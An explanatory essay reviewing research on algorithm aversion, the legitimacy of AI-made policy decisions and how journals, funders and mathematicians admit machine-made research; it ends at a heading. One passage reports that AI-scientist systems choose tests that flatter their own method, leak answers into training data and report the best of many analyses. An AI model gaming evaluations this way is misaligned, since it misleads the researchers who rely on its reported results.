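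The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that people were more willing to bet on the model over another participant than over themselves. They suggested that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm might replace. If so, opinion polls may underestimate resistance from scientists and officials, who are asked to give up their own judgment rather than somebody else's.

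Logg and colleagues also point out that many later papers misread *Algorithm Aversion*, citing it as proof that people distrust machines in general. The original paper found that people turn away from a machine after seeing it err. In its control groups, where nobody had seen the model perform, participants chose the model more often than the human.

Another proposed explanation is that people accept machines for objective tasks and reject them for subjective ones. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) cites earlier research showing that aversion to machines is less likely when a task seems objective or numerical. It also cites Castelo and colleagues (2019), who found that people often remained indifferent between machine and human advice even after learning that the machine performed better.

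The matchmaking result fits this explanation poorly, because attraction seems highly subjective. However, participants were predicting what somebody else would say, which has a correct answer. Logg and colleagues describe other studies in which people were judging what they themselves would enjoy, and preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a program's. So the important distinction may be whether a task requires knowing a particular person, whether or not it involves numbers.

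### Capability and the need for personal treatment

Qin, Zhou and colleagues developed this idea into a general account in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025). People favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the case doesn't need personal treatment. If either condition fails, they favour the human.

Researchers used a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, to test whether people's preference for AI or a human depends on how capable AI seems and how much the task calls for personal treatment. According to The National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*, the meta-analysis covered 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants. Each study had compared preferences for AI and for humans in a particular setting. Coders rated each setting on both factors, and the researchers checked whether the ratings predicted the preferences.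 MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, gives forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples of tasks for which people tend to prefer AI. For a skin cancer diagnosis, however, a patient may want a doctor to consider her own case even if a program is more accurate on average.

The account fits the earlier experiments fairly well. Before seeing any errors, Dietvorst's participants thought the model was more capable than people, and many chose it. After seeing errors, they rated the model and people about equally capable, so the account's first condition was no longer met. They also thought people were better than the model at treating each student individually, but they saw no such advantage in the task about states and airline passengers. But seeing errors reduced use of the model in both tasks, so a wish for individual treatment can't explain the whole effect.

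An important weakness in the evidence for the account is that the capability ratings came from coders, and the participants in a study from ten years earlier may have thought differently about what AI could do. Settings that call for personal treatment also tend to have higher stakes and more sympathetic human experts, and a comparison between studies cannot fully separate these influences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) summarises an earlier review in which aversion was strongest when the human alternative was an expert or someone close to the user. That review also found that people favour human involvement even without evidence that it improves the outcome, which is hard to explain by perceived capability.

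Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from over 119,000 people and likewise found that acceptance depends on capability, but also on the AI's role, the scope of its expertise and how human it seems. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people in consumer research. It suggests that aversion is modest on average, with responses to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to the alternative. If responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of responses to AI would be less favourable than the average response to the alternative. Strong reactions in both directions can produce an average this small, as we would expect if acceptance depends on capability.

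### Moral objections

People may also object to using a machine that they consider competent. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, 20 of which concerned how people should treat the AI itself. The sample matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant saw 12 uses, marked which of five qualities applied to each, and rated its acceptability from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable"). About 70 people rated each use.

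The uses below are the closest to research and government. The percentages are the shares of people who ticked each quality.

| Use of AI | Mean acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 | 33% | 67% | 3% | 17% | 21% |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 57% | 11% | 14% | 29% |
| Determining eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
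| Grading student work without human review | 3.23 | 52% | 44% | 33% | 25% | 67% |
| Choosing your thesis topic for you | 2.99 | 39% | 33% | 61% | 13% | 54% |
| Drafting new political policies | 2.62 | 69% | 29% | 40% | 44% | 65% |
| Designing and running experiments on humans without supervision | 2.09 | 82% | 30% | 40% | 56% | 44% |

Eriksson and colleagues predicted the average acceptability of each use from its ratings on the five qualities, using a model fitted to the other 99 uses. These predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between uses, compared with 69.6% when the model included only risk and benefit.

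Their equation for the 40 uses by organisations shows how this works. Each quality stands for the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

This predicts a score of 4.93 for drug discovery, against an actual 4.89, and 2.39 for drafting policies, against an actual 2.62. Of the predicted 2.5-point gap, unnaturalness accounts for about 0.8, dishonesty for 0.7, risk and benefit together for 0.7, and reduced accountability for the rest. Making policy drafts more reliable might therefore remove only a small part of the objection to them.

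The 91.4% probably exaggerates how much these qualities explain. Participants ticked the qualities just before rating acceptability, and someone who already disliked a use may have ticked "unnatural" to express that dislike. To guard against this, the researchers averaged the ticks with equal weight for two groups, people who found a use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation. That is still substantial for five tick-boxes, but the study can't show that changing a quality would change acceptance.

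The descriptions also differ in how much responsibility they give the AI. Participants rated both "using AI in drug discovery" and "allowing AI to draft new political policies", and the word "allowing" suggests that nobody checks the AI's work. Some of the gap between research and policy in the table may come from this wording. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes and describes the same preference that the polls show, for AI that adds to human abilities over AI that replaces human judgment.

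### What this predicts for research and policy

Data analysis should be among the easiest research tasks to hand over to machines, because it is impersonal and most people would expect a computer to be good at it. The ratings for drug discovery and fraud detection are consistent with this. But in the British survey of AI in research, support for funding fell especially steeply among scientifically literate people. Perhaps they doubt that generative AI is capable, or think that using it is dishonest. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving people the same analysis, with its accuracy established, and changing only the label. The studies discussed here did not do this with scientific work.

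Letting machines choose hypotheses will probably meet more resistance. Dietvorst's participants thought people were better than models at finding underappreciated candidates, and a promising but neglected hypothesis is one. The nearest item in the moral study, letting AI choose a thesis topic, scored below the midpoint, and the most common objection was that it is dishonest. This objection may apply only to students, who are supposed to show they can find a topic themselves. A company looking for a drug has no such duty, and its shareholders would presumably be happy with a good hypothesis from any source.

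Peer review combines both kinds of task. The account predicts that authors would accept a program that looks for statistical errors, since that requires little knowledge of the individual paper. They should be less willing to let it judge whether an unusual paper is important, because they will want someone to consider their case individually. The low score for grading students' work without human review is only indirect evidence for the second prediction. Two-thirds of respondents also said that such grading reduces accountability, which is a separate objection.

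The most thoroughly tested prediction concerns forecasting. People readily use machine forecasts if they haven't seen them fail, and professional forecasters resist them more than lay people do. An official who uses a model to predict the effects of a tax cut has a task much like those in the experiments. But Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after every practice forecast, whereas the official may wait years for a result and then be unable to say how much of it the tax cut caused. She will rarely see the model make a clear error, so she has less reason to abandon it, but she also has little evidence that she should trust it.

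The account is harder to apply to weighing values, such as jobs against clean air. A machine can't seem more capable than a person unless people agree on what a better answer would be, and they often disagree about values. The account therefore predicts that people will prefer a human, which is consistent with the low score for drafting policies. Relying on AI to decide how to vote scored even lower, at 2.11. These ratings don't show whether people object because they think machines weigh values badly or because they think machines have no right to do it.

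### Do the older experiments still hold?

Most of the classic experiments used a simple formula or a one-line description of "an algorithm". Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether people would still be averse to a machine many times more accurate than a human. Their model outperformed people by 13% to 97%, and current AI systems far exceed that on some tasks. But language models make mistakes that a regression formula never would, such as citing papers that don't exist. A reader who catches such a mistake may lose more confidence than someone who learns that a forecast was off by 20 percentiles.

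Everyday use also differs from the experiments in ways that should make people more accepting of machines. Chatbot users can edit all of the output, which gives them far more control than the two percentiles of adjustment that were enough to restore use of a model. They also rarely see the correct answers afterwards. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see, and Kornowicz and colleagues cite several studies in which trust rose with repeated exposure. These findings are compatible with the original result if most exposure comes without feedback, but then daily users' greater trust would be poor evidence that the trust is warranted.

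The data on experienced users are consistent with this but weak. Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between people's experience with AI and their acceptance of its uses, so experience accounts for only about 5% of the variation in acceptance. People were also more accepting of a particular use if they had experience of it, including uses by organisations that they may not have chosen. The study measured everything once, so it can't show whether experience makes people more accepting or accepting people seek out more experience. Zehnle and colleagues describe consumer resistance as "rapidly evolving" and often an artifact of how researchers study it, which is a further reason not to assume that effect sizes from 2015 or 2019 stay constant.

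People still show some aversion to current AI tools. In 2025 Kornowicz and colleagues asked British residents to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm, writing a market analysis. In some versions they consulted a senior analyst, and in others an AI tool such as ChatGPT. The client was disappointed in every version. Participants reported more regret when they had imagined using AI, partly because they blamed the tool less than they blamed the analyst and so had less of an excuse for the failure. The extra regret was smaller when others at the firm normally used AI.

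The participants only imagined the failure and didn't choose the tool themselves, so the experiment can't show how often real employees avoid AI for this reason. But it suggests that what looks like a judgment about competence is partly a fear of having to defend an unusual choice. An earlier study that Kornowicz and colleagues cite found that seeing other people use an AI system increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. A scientist or official may therefore wait for colleagues to use a machine first, even if she believes it would do the job better.

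## What makes a machine's policy decision legitimate to those it binds

A better machine would reassure people who object to AI-drafted policies because they doubt the machine's judgment, but not people who object because they think the decision belongs to them and their fellow citizens.

Suppose a city lets a machine set its annual budget, and the machine moves money from a bus service for elderly residents to a flood wall. It forecasts, correctly, that the bus would have carried 9,000 people a year and that the wall will keep 40 homes a year dry. Which is the better use of the money depends on how many bus passengers count for as much as one dry home. If the number is 200, the wall is worth 8,000 passengers and the city should keep the bus. If it is 250, the wall is worth 10,000 and the city should build it. The forecasts don't provide that number, so somebody has to choose it, and residents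 who would choose a different one aren't wrong about any fact.

Even if everyone in a city agreed on how much bus service to give up for flood protection, it wouldn't be enough for the machine's decision to be right. People would still disagree about the forecasts, and they would have to pay their taxes and do without the bus years before anyone knew how often the river floods. They therefore need a way of deciding that the losing side will go along with, including those who never come to believe the forecast.

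### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists usually trace the legitimacy of a decision to three sources. Fritz Scharpf identified two of them, citizens' participation (input) and results (output). Vivien Schmidt added the quality of the process in between (throughput). *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) applies this scheme to political decisions that use AI.

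Input legitimacy depends on who had a say. In the city, residents would need some influence over how the machine weighs bus passengers against homes kept dry, either directly or through councillors they can vote out. A machine that learned from past budgets would instead repeat the priorities of past councils. Estimating residents' wishes from social media would miss people who rarely post. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which people saw decisions as less legitimate when the decisions were based on general internet data rather than data gathered for the purpose.

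Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the process that turns residents' views into a city budget treats districts evenly, whether outsiders can follow it, and whether anyone has to answer for it. The machine might treat districts more evenly than councillors who favour their own voters. But if it published only a list of amounts, nobody could tell how it arrived at them.

Output legitimacy depends on how well the decision works. Researchers ask people whether they expect it to achieve its aims and whether they are satisfied with it. A resident may expect a flood wall to keep homes dry but still be dissatisfied because they wanted a bus service instead.

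The case for letting machines make policy decisions rests almost entirely on results. Defenders of the European Union have long argued for it in a similar way, saying that voters have weak control over it but that it solves problems its member states couldn't solve alone. This makes the EU a natural place to test whether people would give up some of their say for better results.

Such tests can measure only whether people believe a decision is legitimate. They can't establish whether people are right, because people can misjudge whether a process is fair.

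### A machine that divides the EU budget

There is little evidence, since only 21 of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed dealt with public administration, and few researchers have tested decisions that bind a whole society. Starke and Lünich tested one in April 2019 with 572 members of an unpaid German survey panel. Everyone read a short text about how the EU divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the result. In one version, EU politicians made the decision alone, as they do now. In another, an AI system proposed the division and the politicians passed it. In the third, the AI system decided alone.

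Respondents then rated the process and its result on five-point scales. The table shows how far each AI version scored below the version with politicians alone.

| What respondents rated | AI proposes, politicians approve | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens had a say (input) | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate (throughput) | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
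| Whether the EU would achieve its goals (output) | No clear difference | 0.22 lower |
| Whether they accepted the decision and were satisfied with it (output) | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

Starke and Lünich expected participants to rate the AI system higher than the politicians on output. Participants rated it lower when it decided alone, although they had all seen the same budget. People evidently judge a result partly by who produced it, so a city whose machine set a better budget couldn't count on residents to notice.

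Approval by politicians removed all of the AI system's clear disadvantages except the one on input. Respondents gave the politicians' own process only 1.90 out of 5 for input, and they thought an AI system would give them even less say.

Some of the low ratings may reflect what respondents weren't told. They read that the AI system would use all available data to get the best result, but not what would count as best, so they had to judge it without knowing how it would weigh one goal against another. But those who read that the AI system decided alone still put the politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5. Some of them may not have pictured full automation, so the true differences could be larger. The panel was also better educated than the German population.

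The follow-up by Lünich and colleagues used a more representative sample and examined the siting of wind turbines, an issue that divides German communities. In the summer of 2022, 1,205 people each judged one of two processes. In one, an AI system used technical data and data on local acceptance to propose sites, and a regional authority approved them. In the other, a citizens' council proposed the sites to the same authority. The AI process scored 0.23 points lower on input, with no detectable difference in throughput or output. Half the respondents also read a minister's warning that energy had become a weapon, which had no detectable effect on their ratings of either process.

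A gap of 0.23 is small, given that the study compared the AI system with citizens' councils. German planners don't routinely use these councils, so the human process gave people more say than the one an AI system would usually replace. Lünich and colleagues think the gap might be smaller if the comparison were with ordinary administration. They also cite a German survey in which only about 15% supported the use of AI in political decisions. People may be more accepting of a particular use, with a named authority in charge, than of AI in political decisions generally.

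Opinions about wind power mattered much more than the use of AI. People who liked wind turbines were far more likely to be satisfied with the decision and also more likely to call the process fair. If people judge a process partly by whether they like its result, a better process may do little to win over those who lose from the decision.

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) found, as the polls did, that people prefer AI that advises to AI that decides. In its three British studies, people also wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and were more accepting of AI when a decision was not very ideological.

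### Losing control

Approval by a politician should reassure people only if they think the politician could refuse. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied what happens when human control weakens. They used principal-agent theory, which examines what can go wrong when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it can't fully supervise. Here the government and its citizens are the principals and the AI system is the agent. The principals may lose control because they can't follow how the system decides, no longer have the staff to take the work back, or can't effectively challenge its decisions.

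The researchers recruited 1,198 people in the UK through an online panel, matching the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read descriptions of three government tasks: processing tax returns, approving welfare claims and assessing defendants for bail. These tasks are administration rather than policy-making, but the questions were about government as a whole.

Each respondent saw one of five versions of each description, chosen at random. In one version officials did the work, and in another AI did it faster and more consistently. The other three repeated these benefits but added one problem: officials had become dependent on the AI, its decisions were hard to appeal, or nobody could follow how it made them. After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that people were losing control of its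 decisions.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but officials depend on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but appeals are difficult | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but nobody can follow it | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits raised people's trust by half a point, but also raised their sense of losing control by about a third of a point. People can apparently think government works better while feeling they have less control over it. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage governments to hand over more work, and the public later notices what it can no longer check or reverse.

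Each of the three problems more than cancelled the gain in trust. Between 65% and 71% of respondents who read about one of these problems wanted the state to use less AI.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of opacity, dependence or weak appeals alone, because the descriptions also included actual or suspected failures. Critics accused the opaque welfare system of disadvantaging single parents and minorities, and the tax office that depended on AI had been unable to find the cause of systematic errors. One tax description also shared wording with one of the two questions about control. The description referred to the AI as "an anonymous machine", and the question was whether "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affected people's lives.

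The human versions weren't neutral either, because they described officials as slow and inconsistent. The extra trust in AI may only reflect approval of faster tax refunds. In the welfare case, where applicants to human officials often waited four to six weeks, trust in AI wasn't clearly lower than trust in officials, even when the AI version involved dependence and difficult appeals. Some people may prefer a fast system with serious flaws to a slow one.

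A more important limitation is that no version had officials as opaque or as hard to challenge as the AI, so the experiment can't separate people's reactions to machines from their reactions to unaccountable government of any kind.

The tax description with difficult appeals helps to interpret the EU experiment. In that description, a human auditor still had to sign every assessment, but too few auditors remained to read what they signed. This formally resembles the arrangement in which an AI system proposes a budget and politicians pass it, which respondents rated about as highly as politicians alone on everything except input. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different countries and decisions, but human approval probably reassures people only as long as they think someone reads the proposal and could reject it.

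### Whether the losers accept the decision

Any city budget will disappoint some people. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they didn't get their way. A city that used a machine to set its budget would need this consent as much as a city whose elected council sets it.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used AI to try to increase the legitimacy of decisions without letting the AI decide anything. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had previously spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half of all participants, some interviewed and some not, saw a display of the people interviewed. It showed a language model's prediction of how strongly each person would support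 the proposal, and participants could listen to recordings of the interviewees describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

Among participants who hadn't done the interview, those who saw the display reported understanding the decision better, by 0.77 standard deviations, and trusting it more, by 0.71. Their willingness to abide by it rose by only 0.34, just short of statistical significance, and their support for the policies didn't measurably change. People on the losing side can therefore come to trust a decision more without agreeing with it, but greater trust doesn't guarantee that they will abide by it.

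The display raised trust much less among people who had done the interview, by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when they lost. If so, giving people more say can make a loss harder to accept, even though the interview also made them feel more heard. This finding needs repeating, because each group had fewer than 50 people. The researchers also invited interviewed participants back but recruited new people for the other groups, so the returning and new participants may have differed from the start.

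The comparison also favors the display, because participants who didn't see it learned little about how anyone else had reached their views. A council that published the arguments for its decision might gain some of the same trust without any AI.

The results also show that trust is easily misplaced. Fulay and colleagues had fixed the outcomes in advance so that everyone would lose, and chose which profiles to display so that the crowd appeared to oppose each participant. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but hearing their own recording among the profiles reassured them. The recordings were genuine, but participants couldn't tell from them how the researchers had chosen the crowd. A government could use the same technique to make an arbitrary decision look like the will of the people.

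### The threat of algocracy

Whether people accept a machine's decision can't settle whether they ought to. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, argues that algorithms can undermine the legitimacy of public decisions. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit people's opportunities to take part in and understand them.

Danaher distinguishes hidden systems from opaque ones. A system is hidden if people don't know what data it collects or how officials use that data. It is opaque if people couldn't follow its reasoning even with full access to the system. If a city's budget program is a large neural network, the city can end secrecy by publishing it, but a resident still couldn't work out from its billions of numbers why she lost her bus service. Danaher considers opacity at least as serious a problem as secrecy.

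Danaher's argument about algorithms follows one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at identifying them, knowing better doesn't give someone authority over people who could reasonably reject her claim to know better. Danaher argues that a legitimate process has to let people take part and understand what is happening, and that a machine can prevent both even when its decisions are excellent.

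He considers two responses, resisting such systems and accommodating them while preserving a role for people. He concludes that neither is likely to work without risking other things we value in public decision-making.

One reply is that human government is opaque too. The city's present budget may result from private deals between parties and a spreadsheet that only two people in the finance department understand. Councillors may then publish reasons that had little to do with how they voted. If a budget is illegitimate whenever ordinary residents can't follow how it was made, most budgets written by people are illegitimate too.

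*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, an essay, argues that algorithms classify people much as bureaucracies do, but less visibly, and that they reach further into everyday life. The difference in visibility is real, but it can change. For example, a city could run its budget program thousands of times with different figures to see what changes the result, which it couldn't do with a finance committee.

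Accountability is a better reason to treat machines differently. Residents can question a councillor and vote her out, but they cannot vote out a machine. If a machine drafts the budget, they can still vote out the councillors who adopt it. The councillors therefore remain accountable as long as they understand the budget well enough to reject it and sometimes would.

People may also accept a machine's decisions as legitimate because it governs better. Bansak and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a program for choosing where to place refugees could raise their employment by roughly 40% to 70%. A refugee who finds work because of it may not care that no official can explain the match. But the program does better only if employment is the right aim, and a refugee who would rather live near her cousins might disagree. Better performance is a strong argument when people agree on the aim and can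 measure the result, but decisions about city budgets rarely meet either condition.

Danaher's argument is meant to apply to machines that decide well, so superior performance doesn't remove his concern. As machines improve, people lose more by insisting on taking part and are more tempted to stop. This is close to the "failure by success" that Wuttke and colleagues describe.

Danaher's argument is too strong if it requires every citizen to understand every decision, because no large government has ever met that standard. A more reasonable requirement is that someone citizens can question and remove understands each decision well enough to reject it. A council that uses a machine can meet this requirement, unless it approves whatever the machine proposes.

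### What explanation and appeal could fix

Better explanations can deal with much of the objection to opacity. One method, the counterfactual explanation, is to tell people what would have changed the decision. A benefits office might tell a claimant that she would have qualified if her income had been £20 a week lower. She can then check whether the office recorded her income correctly.

In the city, the same method would show that the machine would have kept the bus if it had valued one dry home at fewer than 225 passengers (9,000 divided by 40). This is a good explanation, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because many residents who learn which value judgment led to the loss of the bus will want to know who chose the number.

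An appeal can correct mistakes in individual cases if it reaches a person with the time, skill and power to overturn the decision. Keeping such people is expensive, because much of the money an office saves with AI may come from dismissing them. Appeals are also less useful against policy. Someone with a wrong tax bill can show that the office misapplied the rules, but a resident whose bus route has been cut usually can't, and has to persuade the council or vote it out.

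A city that uses a machine to write its budget could become dependent on it, even if the machine's decisions were explained and open to appeal. To be able to take the work back, the city has to keep staff who can write a budget without the machine, even though they will seem like a waste of money in good years.

Wuttke and colleagues tested bad appeals and opaque systems but not good appeals and clear explanations, so it isn't known how far these measures would restore people's sense of control. People also felt a greater loss of control after reading only about the benefits of AI, so some of that feeling might remain even if a government fixed every problem the researchers described.

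However good the machine becomes, it has no authority to decide how to weigh bus service against keeping homes dry. More accurate forecasts wouldn't give it that authority, and neither would a clear explanation of its choice. Residents could vote to let the machine decide, which would give its budgets some input legitimacy. But every year there are new voters who never agreed to this, so the arrangement would stay legitimate only if they could end it. The city would therefore need enough staff to manage without the machine.

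A council could instead set the exchange rates itself, such as how many bus passengers a flooded home is worth, let the machine work out a budget from them, and then vote on the result. This would leave the value judgments with people whom residents can vote out. But councillors often manage to agree on a budget because they don't have to agree on the reasons for it, so having to publish the rates might make it harder to pass any budget at all.

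## How journals, funders and mathematicians admit machine-made research

A scientific result doesn't need the consent of people who dislike it because, unlike a city budget, it binds nobody. But it does need other researchers to rely on it. Few of them have time to check it, so they depend on the funder that paid for the work, the referees who recommended it, the journal that published it and the authors who answer for it. Funders and journals mostly let researchers use machines, but they want a person to take responsibility for the results. In mathematics, a program can now check some results so thoroughly that nobody has to trust whoever produced them.

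### Why a machine can't be an author

A few papers listed ChatGPT as a coauthor within weeks of its release in November 2022. Early in 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in every field, said that an AI tool can't be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors said the same a few months later. Both objected because authors have to approve the final text, declare conflicts of interest and answer for the work if the data turn out to be wrong. A program can't do any of this in a way that a journal could enforce. Researchers may still use AI tools if they disclose how and take responsibility for everything the tools produce.

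This requirement for human sign-off barely specifies how much of the work a person has to do. It suits a case like RAND's, where models wrote most of the report and the coauthors checked every reference. It is harder to apply to a result that nobody has read in full. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He can vouch for how he got the proof, but he can't give the assurance about each step that journals expect from an author. Mathematicians still accepted the proof within a day, for reasons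 that had very little to do with his signature.

### How funders and preprint servers limit submissions

Machines reduce the work of writing a grant application but not of judging one. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, announced two rules that took effect that September. It would no longer treat an application as the applicant's own idea if AI had substantially developed the whole or any section of it. It also limited each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year. One investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

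The rule on originality depends on somebody detecting the machine's work, and "substantially developed" is open to interpretation. The cap can be enforced without detecting AI. It limits a scientist who writes 40 applications by hand just as much as one who uses AI, but a scientist who uses AI to write three is at risk only if the NIH finds out. The NIH was protecting its reviewers' time and the fairness of the competition, so its rules don't show whether it shares the British public's reluctance to pay for research that uses generative AI.

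Preprint servers, which publish papers before any journal has reviewed them, face much the same problem. The largest, arXiv, has volunteer moderators who check whether a submission is on topic and looks like research, but not whether it is correct. At the end of October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed them. Such papers need no new experiments, so language models had made them especially easy to produce. Moderators couldn't read them all and began relying on referees at journals and conferences, which partly defeats the purpose of a preprint.

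### Machine-written papers and machine-written reviews

In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI tested whether a paper written entirely by machine could pass peer review. Its system, the AI Scientist, chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote the text. With the organisers' agreement, the company submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-made but not which ones. One of the three, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

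One acceptance out of three at a workshop is a modest result. People had picked which of the system's papers to submit, workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and Sakana itself judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. AI systems have also improved much since then. The test measured reviewing as much as it measured the machine, because the reviewers saw only the finished papers. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, cite work that found characteristic faults in such systems, which may choose tests on which their own method does well, let the answers leak into the training data, or run many analyses and report the best one. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper is likely to miss all of these faults.

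A journal could catch more of them by asking for the code and a complete record of the experiments, including those that failed. Someone would then have to read the record, and a machine may write thousands of pages overnight. The obvious solution is to have a second machine read it, but the rules on using machines are stricter for reviewers than for authors.

Since 2023, the NIH has barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, chiefly because this would mean uploading confidential ideas to a company's server. Machine-learning conferences have allowed more use of AI. The 2026 AAAI conference gave each paper an extra review written by AI. The review carried no score, and people made the decisions. ICML, another large conference, offered two policies for 2026. One barred reviewers from using language models, and the other let them use one to understand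 a paper or polish their prose, but not to judge the paper.

Many reviewers had evidently begun using language models without waiting for permission. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang, Izzo and colleagues compared word frequencies in conference reviews with those in reviews known to come from people or from a model. They estimated that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting as entirely machine-written. Pangram has a commercial interest in finding a lot of AI text, though the rise is not surprising.

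Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to biomedical papers in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. Some words, such as "delves", became far more common after ChatGPT's release than earlier trends would predict. From this excess, they calculated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The figure is a minimum because a model can easily write an abstract without any of these words.

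None of these studies measured concealment directly. An author who asked a model to tidy her English counts the same as one who let it write the whole abstract, and the word counts don't show which authors told the journal. But a rule that relies on disclosure favors people who secretly break it. Journals could avoid this problem if they could check that a result was right regardless of who or what wrote it, which mathematicians have spent half a century learning to do.

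### Proofs that nobody can check by hand

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing all possible maps to well over a thousand configurations, which a computer then checked. Referees could follow the reduction but couldn't repeat the computer's work by hand. Many mathematicians were uneasy about the proof because the program might contain a mistake and because a long list of cases didn't show why four colours were enough.

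In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Their proof also depended on heavy computation. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts what followed. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for four years and said they were "99%" certain that it was correct. Hales concluded that only a machine could settle the matter. In January 2003 he announced a project to rewrite the proof in a form that a computer could check, and he finished it in August 2014.

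Appel and Haken used a computer to carry out part of a proof. Hales's later project was formal verification, which means writing out every step, including those a human reader would take for granted, so that a program can confirm that each follows from the ones before it. The program doesn't need any insight into the subject. Xataka compares it to an auditor who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. Georges Gonthier formally verified the four-colour theorem in 2005.

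Most mathematicians who check proofs by computer now use Lean, a programming language that began at Microsoft in the early 2010s. A large, complicated part of Lean translates what the user writes into a very basic logical language. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks the translation step by step. A mistake in the large part does no harm as long as the kernel catches the resulting faulty proof, so users have to trust only the kernel. Kernels have had bugs too, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written versions in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

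The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where researchers build on far more results than they can check themselves. For years Lean did little to relieve the bottleneck because people had to write the code themselves, which was laborious. AI has removed most of that labour. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to company figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17. Hales had needed more than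 11 years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

### How mathematicians received the 722 manuscripts

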